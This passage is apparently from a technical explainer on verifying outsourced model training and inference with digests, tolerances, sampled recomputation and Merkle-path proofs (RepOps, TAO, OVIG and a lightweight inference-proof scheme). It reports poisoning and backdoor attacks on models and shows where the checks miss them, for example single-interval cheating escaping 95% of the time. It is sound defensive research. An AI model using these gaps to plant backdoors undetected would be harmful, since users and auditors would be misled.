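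RepOps needs no log, but it can't use the fastest algorithms. On a T4 GPU, multiplying large matrices took about 35% longer than with PyTorch's usual software. On an RTX 3090, it took 60% to 70% longer, although the paper's introduction gives the overhead as below 30%. The library supports only float32 and one GPU per provider, while developers usually train large models in lower precision on many GPUs.

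### Comparing numbers outside the hash

Another approach is to accept small numerical differences. A verifier can use digests to confirm exactly which numbers each party claimed, then compare those numbers within a tolerance. Comparing the digests alone wouldn't work, because no canonical serialisation gives all nearly equal numbers the same bytes.

TAO, the protocol by Yao and colleagues, works this way for inference (running a trained model). The model owner publishes one Merkle root for the weights and another for the list of operations. A provider who runs the model publishes a digest that combines both roots with the digests of the input and output. Anyone can rerun the model and challenge the output within a set period.

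Yao and colleagues set the tolerances by running each model on four types of GPU, measuring how far the results of each operation differ, and tripling those differences. In a dispute, the provider divides the model into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output differs by more than its tolerance. They repeat this within the chosen part until one operation remains. They don't search for the first differing digest because that search would stop at a harmless rounding difference.

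The challenger can then test that operation against a theoretical bound on rounding error or ask a committee to vote using the measured limits, which are 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models. In simulated attacks, a provider altered intermediate results as much as the check allowed. No attack changed a prediction under the measured limits, but up to 2.4% succeeded on Qwen3-8B under the theoretical bounds.

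The root for the weights prevents the provider from substituting another model's weights during a dispute. But unless someone reruns the model, the root doesn't show that the provider used those weights.

A tolerance is useful only if errors between honest runs are small. Jin and colleagues, who also compare recomputed tensors within a tolerance, found that errors in bfloat16 inference were large enough for an attacker to exploit. Float32 reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

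This table compares the measured costs of the three approaches:

| | Recorded rounding | RepOps | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra running time | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor | Training Llama-1B: 67% on an A100, 374% on a T4 | 0.3% for Qwen3-8B |
| Extra data | 20 MB per step for GPT-2, 96 MB for ResNet-50 | None | Limits for each operation |
| Exact digests match between honest parties | Yes | Yes | No |
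| Tested on | Training | Training and inference | Inference |

The figures come from different models and hardware, so they give only a rough comparison. They also leave out the computation needed to repeat the work. In TAO, a challenger has to rerun the model to detect an error, then do computation equivalent to another 0.39 to 1.24 runs to locate it.

### OVIG: sampled checks of outsourced training

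*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with a tolerance to check training by an outside provider. The provider saves the weights being trained at regular intervals, along with any optimiser state, and publishes a Merkle root of all the saved states when training ends. A public random number selects the intervals to check only after the provider publishes the root. A committee then repeats the training in each selected interval from its saved starting point.

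The committee computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with each weight, at both its own final weights and the provider's, using the same batch of data. The differences between the two gradients must stay within limits measured in honest runs on different types of GPU. The committee compares gradients rather than the weights themselves because steps such as clipping (capping the size of an update) can hide the effects of cheating on the weights.

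Some checks need no tolerance, and a verifier can do them by comparing tensor digests, without repeating any training. The first saved state must equal the agreed starting weights, the last must equal the weights in the delivered model, and any weights that the provider was not supposed to train must be unchanged.

In the tests, checking against the limits caught every instance of four kinds of cheating, including skipped data and undeclared low precision. Su and colleagues also tried to make Qwen3-4B give chosen wrong answers by altering its gradients. The attack succeeded in 86% of cases without a check and in none when the alterations had to stay within OVIG's limits. Honest intervals failed the check at most 1.1% of the time, with the highest rate occurring when the limits came from a different dataset.

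Su and colleagues estimated the computation and storage needed to verify a million-step run that trains 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. With a saved state every 2,000 steps, a five-member committee and checks on 5% of the intervals, verification adds 14.3% to the computation. The saved states take up 46 GiB, compared with 91 TiB if the provider saved every step. Training all four billion weights in float32 would raise storage to about 8 TB, even without optimiser state.

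The perfect detection rates apply only to intervals that the committee repeats. In this example, it repeats 25 of 500, so a provider who cheats in one interval escapes detection 95% of the time. Cheating in one interval may be enough to change a chosen prediction. In another experiment, altering 100 of 10,000 steps did so, and ten such changes lowered ResNet's accuracy only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

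OVIG therefore relies on a deposit that the provider loses if caught, about $493 in this example. That may deter a provider who wants to save on computing costs, but someone who badly wants to plant a backdoor might accept the risk. The committee also needs an honest majority, and OVIG doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser state.

### Opening a few weights to check an answer

A client who sends a question to a large model usually can't rerun the model to check the answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the client to check a small random part of the calculation instead. The client starts with a trusted Merkle root of the model's weights. The server runs the model, builds a second Merkle tree from all the intermediate results and sends that tree's root with the answer. The client then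 picks a random path from the output back to the input, and the server reveals the weights and results needed to check each number on that path.

Suppose the client has the root for the original toy model, but the server uses the altered version with a 9 at position [0, 2] of b.weight. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), layer b gives (14, 0, 7) instead of (5, 0, 7), and layer a gives (35, 99). The client chooses to check the 35. The server reveals the first row of a.weight, its bias and the three inputs, and the client confirms that 1 × 14 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 7 + 0 = 35.

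Next, the client picks one of those three inputs at random. If it picks the 14, the server has to reveal the first row of the original b.weight, (0, 5, 0, 0), because the altered row doesn't match the root. The original row gives 5, so the check fails. If the client picks the 0 or the 7, the check passes, so one path detects this change a third of the time.

This protocol needs a Merkle tree with small leaves to keep the proof short, so the model digest D wouldn't be enough. For Llama-2-7B, the server took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to its intermediate results. The proof for one path was about 3.4 MB, and the client checked it in 12 milliseconds. zkLLM, which proves the entire calculation cryptographically, took 388 seconds to produce a 183 kB proof.

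The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues expect a different model to change so many intermediate results that almost any path will expose it. In a test with two image classifiers, all 176,100 random paths showed a measurable difference, and their attempts to forge the intermediate results for Llama-2-7B also failed. But if an attacker can confine the change to one number in a layer of 4,096, a single random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it. For an even chance of detection, the client would need about 2,800 paths, and their proofs could total nearly 10 GB if the paths shared no data.

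The protocol also reveals some of the weights to the client, so it doesn't suit a company that wants to keep its model secret. Like any check against a reference digest, it relies on the published root being correct.
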